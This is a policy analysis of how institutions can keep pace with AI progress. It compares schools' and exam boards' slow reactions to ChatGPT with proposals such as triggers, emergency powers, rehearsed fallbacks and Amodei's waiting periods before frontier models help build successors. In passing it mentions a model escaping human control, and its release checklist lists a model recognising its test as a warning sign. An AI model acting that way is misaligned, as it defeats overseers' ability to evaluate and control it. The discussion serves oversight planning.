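The time available to adapt may be too short. Toner worries that very fast progress could bring several threats at once, or that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Adaptation is also a response to misuse, and Toner is much less confident that it would work against a model that escapes human control, which could do harm before anyone outside the company that built it has a copy.

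### Shorter response

A trigger is a rule, set in advance, for what to do when a measurement crosses a threshold. Because institutions make the decision before the event, triggers are the most promising remedy for delays like Ohio's, where most of the time passed before the state had a law. An exam board could have agreed in 2021 to supervise coursework once an AI tool passed the previous year's tasks. The Durham physicists' results would then have been good grounds for acting within a month of ChatGPT's release.

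In Liu's warehouse example, regulators would begin a review if robots' operating hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10%. The numbers are illustrative, but Liu argues that rough thresholds, which regulators can revise, are better than waiting until the damage is obvious.

The choice of measure can undermine a trigger. A trigger tied to METR's doubling time could have fired when METR changed its tasks, even though no model had changed. Companies may also game the measure. Liu recommends records that outsiders can audit, independent checks and regular revision. A trigger that only starts a review may save little time, because the review still has to end in a decision.

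**Emergency powers.** In mid-2026 the American government showed that it could restrict a model quickly, and why it needs rules for doing so. Nolan describes two months in which the administration restricted and selectively released models with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, which the Commerce Department lifted on 30 June after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Officials also made OpenAI postpone GPT-5.6's general release and offer it in restricted tiers, because its abilities resembled those that had worried them in Anthropic's models.

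An essay in Lawfare argues that a process with unknown standards and contested legal authority is unlikely to produce reliable safety benefits. It adds that a government that reviews only releases will miss models that companies use internally. Amodei's November essay asks for a power to block both release and internal use, under a defined administrative process. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports this power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

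Agreeing on powers beforehand can shorten a decision to hours, as the cancellation of England's exams showed in 2020. But officials may then treat a rushed decision as settled. Italy's order against OpenAI ended after 29 days because the company had specific faults to fix, whereas New York's block had no conditions for ending it. Emergency powers should therefore include a test for lifting the restriction.

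Limits on access to AI capabilities should be rare because they are hard to enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that enforcing limits on nuclear weapons has taken an inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. Nuclear inspectors could look for enriched uranium, but once an AI capability becomes cheap, there is no physical bottleneck that is as easy to monitor.

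A **rehearsed fallback** is a temporary way of working that an institution has practised and can switch to while it designs something better. It saves time at the design stage, which took many months in education. England had no fallback when it cancelled exams in 2020, so officials had to invent a grading system under pressure. That autumn, Ofqual based grades in almost every subject on exams alone, which would also have been a reasonable fallback for coursework after ChatGPT.

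For an AI overseer, a fallback might be a list of trusted customers who keep access while everyone else waits, or an older model that hospitals can return to. The fallback also needs thorough testing before it is used, as Ofqual's poorly tested grading model showed.

A rule that expires on a fixed date unless someone renews it, like New York's moratorium, forces a decision about whether to keep it. England's coursework guidance had no such deadline, and in 2025 one of its example references still cited ChatGPT 3.5. But a deadline doesn't guarantee a good decision, and the EU met one of its deadlines by postponing the rules. Very frequent revision also causes problems, because everyone who copied the old rule has to update their version.

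### Adapting before the rules arrive

Some protections don't depend on rules for AI developers. Bernardi and colleagues trace harm through five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use succeeds, and wider damage follows. Policies for the most advanced AI mostly act on the first two steps, while societal adaptation acts on the other three by avoiding, defending against or remedying harm.

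One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff. The company can avoid some attacks by making staff contact details harder to find. It can defend against others by training staff and letting very few people open the most sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted among the real ones can limit the damage.

In education, supervised exams avoid the problem of AI-written essays, and asking students to explain their essays is a defence against it. Re-marking old essays would be the remedy, but a university can rarely work out what grades they should have earned. Remedies in general have this weakness, and they would be useless after a catastrophe.

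Institutions can start adapting before anyone knows which model will cause trouble. England, for example, had cut coursework before ChatGPT was released, which happened to protect its grades. Carrying out the changes is harder, because thousands of organisations have to make them. Judging by education, this takes years unless someone sets deadlines and pays for the work.

Overseers could find their slow stages by timing them. Liu proposes measuring how long institutions take to notice a problem and act on it, and how long help takes to reach the people affected. Overseers also need to measure what share of incidents they hear about, because an agency that responds within a week to every incident it hears about is still slow overall if it hears about only a tenth of them.

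### Slower change

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Zvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the request is to prepare mechanisms for future coordination. The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

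The signatories wanted government help because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that progress may soon require a slowdown and that no lab can risk slowing down first.

On 30 November, ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, Amodei (2026) made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It outlines legislation with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The aim is to stop a cycle in which each model quickly builds a better one without human understanding.

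Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days as an experiment. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei says the delay helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

Lifland's group has modelled how much time these measures would provide. Its median estimates are very uncertain, and for the waiting periods it assumes that companies apply the wait to every improvement.

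| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the same model, the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Even so, time spent fixing security problems can be worth more than the delay.

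### What fits into 60 to 90 days

Schools and exam bodies would have done very little in a wait this long. The table compares the wait with how long they took to react to ChatGPT.

| Response | Reaction time in days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's block, as confirmed to the press | 34 | Yes | Yes |
| First policy at a top-500 university | 34 | Yes | Yes |
| International Baccalaureate's first position | 89 | No | Yes |
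| First guidance from England's exam boards | 118 | No | No |
| Guidance in half the American states | 763–793 | No | No |
| Deadline for AI policies in Ohio's districts | 1,309 | No | No |
| Redesigned A level coursework | More than 1,461 | No | No |

Fewer than one in ten of the world's top 500 universities had a policy within 90 days of ChatGPT's release. A 90-day wait is therefore long enough for the first blocks and the earliest policies, but too short for most guidance and much too short for a redesign.

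The comparison overstates how much the wait would help, because Amodei's rule would restrict how a company uses a model in its own research and would not by itself delay the public release. A school or a water company could face the new model on the first day of the wait. The wait would only make the model after that arrive slightly later.

A short wait could still achieve a lot if overseers prepared beforehand. Australia's university regulator collected its action plans in about a month, and the EU's AI Office started using its new powers within three weeks. In 60 to 90 days, an overseer that already had a trigger for action, the legal power to act and a rehearsed fallback could test a model, decide whether to restrict it and warn the organisations most at risk.

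An institution that began by drafting a law would probably still be drafting it when the wait ended. Amodei first called for a slowdown on 12 September, and the leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House 17 days later. By 30 November, 79 days after the call, there was no new law.

### The critics of pacing

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but businesses that build many small custom models can't.

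This criticism fits some parts of the plan better than others. Audits, risk assessments and embedded evaluators cost small companies proportionately more. A waiting period for models significantly more capable than earlier ones would probably hurt the leading developer most, and it would not affect a firm adapting a small model for its accounts department unless legislators defined the category badly. Legislators could also limit audits to these more capable models, though safety advocates point out that small models can be dangerous too, particularly if people can download them and remove their safeguards.

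Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Education offers some support for this. Existing general rules, such as the requirement that students submit their own work, needed no new legislation when ChatGPT appeared. But exam boards struggled to prove who had broken the rule, and people harmed by an AI system may also struggle to prove their case. Liability also works mainly by making companies fear a lawsuit, which is weak protection against harm too large for any company to pay for.

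Other critics think the proposal is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait almost absurdly short. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extreme capability. Six such waits would total 84 days, which is less time than England's exam boards took to publish a document about coursework.

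Lifland likes waiting periods and thinks the 14-day version is useful practice, but wants longer ones and caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Lifland would go further and pause that research as soon as possible while seeking an international deal. Lifland thinks making the risk very small takes many years of slower progress, far more than America's lead over China allows. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

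The education record can't settle that dispute, which depends on how hard it is to make AI safe and whether China would agree. But it is evidence against relying on a short wait alone, because a wait of 60 to 90 days suits an institution that has already decided what to do, and most institutions in the record hadn't begun to decide.

### A checklist for one release

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer tells CAISI, America's AI testing centre, that a new model can break into the control systems of water utilities without expert help. The developer plans to release it with safeguards on 31 March. CAISI's staff expect a downloadable model with the same ability, and no reliable safeguards, by 31 March 2028. The warning time is 30 days and the adaptation buffer is 396 days. The thresholds and dates in this example are invented.

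| Step | Action | Deadline | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare | Agree that three successful break-ins in ten simulated attacks trigger a restriction. Name the official who can impose it and the law that allows it. Rehearse with an older model. | Before any notice arrives | The plan has no named official |
| 2. Test | Run the ten attacks. Ask embedded evaluators how the developer already uses the model, and ask the developer not to build its successor with it yet. | 14 March 2027 | The model appears to recognise the test |
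| 3. Decide | If the model crosses the threshold, limit access to vetted security teams and state what would end the restriction. | 15 March 2027 | Officials ask for more study without setting a date |
| 4. Fall back | Warn utilities, and have those most at risk cut remote access or switch to manual control. | 31 March 2027 | Staff have never practised manual control |
| 5. Review | End the restriction unless the official renews it with written reasons. Update the forecast for the downloadable model. | 13 June 2027 | The official renews it without new tests |
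| 6. Use the buffer | Help utilities repair their systems, and count those that have finished. | 31 March 2028 | CAISI counts the guides it has published instead |

CAISI should record the dates of the notice, the test result, the decision and each utility's repairs, so that it can see which step to speed up next time.

The last step, the repairs, is the most likely to fail. The first five steps involve a developer, a few officials and some security teams, but the repairs involve thousands of local utilities, much as training America's teachers involves thousands of school districts. That training has already taken far longer than 396 days, so 396 days probably won't be enough to reach every utility. CAISI would do better to start with the utilities that serve the most people, and to tell the rest by the June review that they may have to keep their control systems off the internet when the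 downloadable model arrives.
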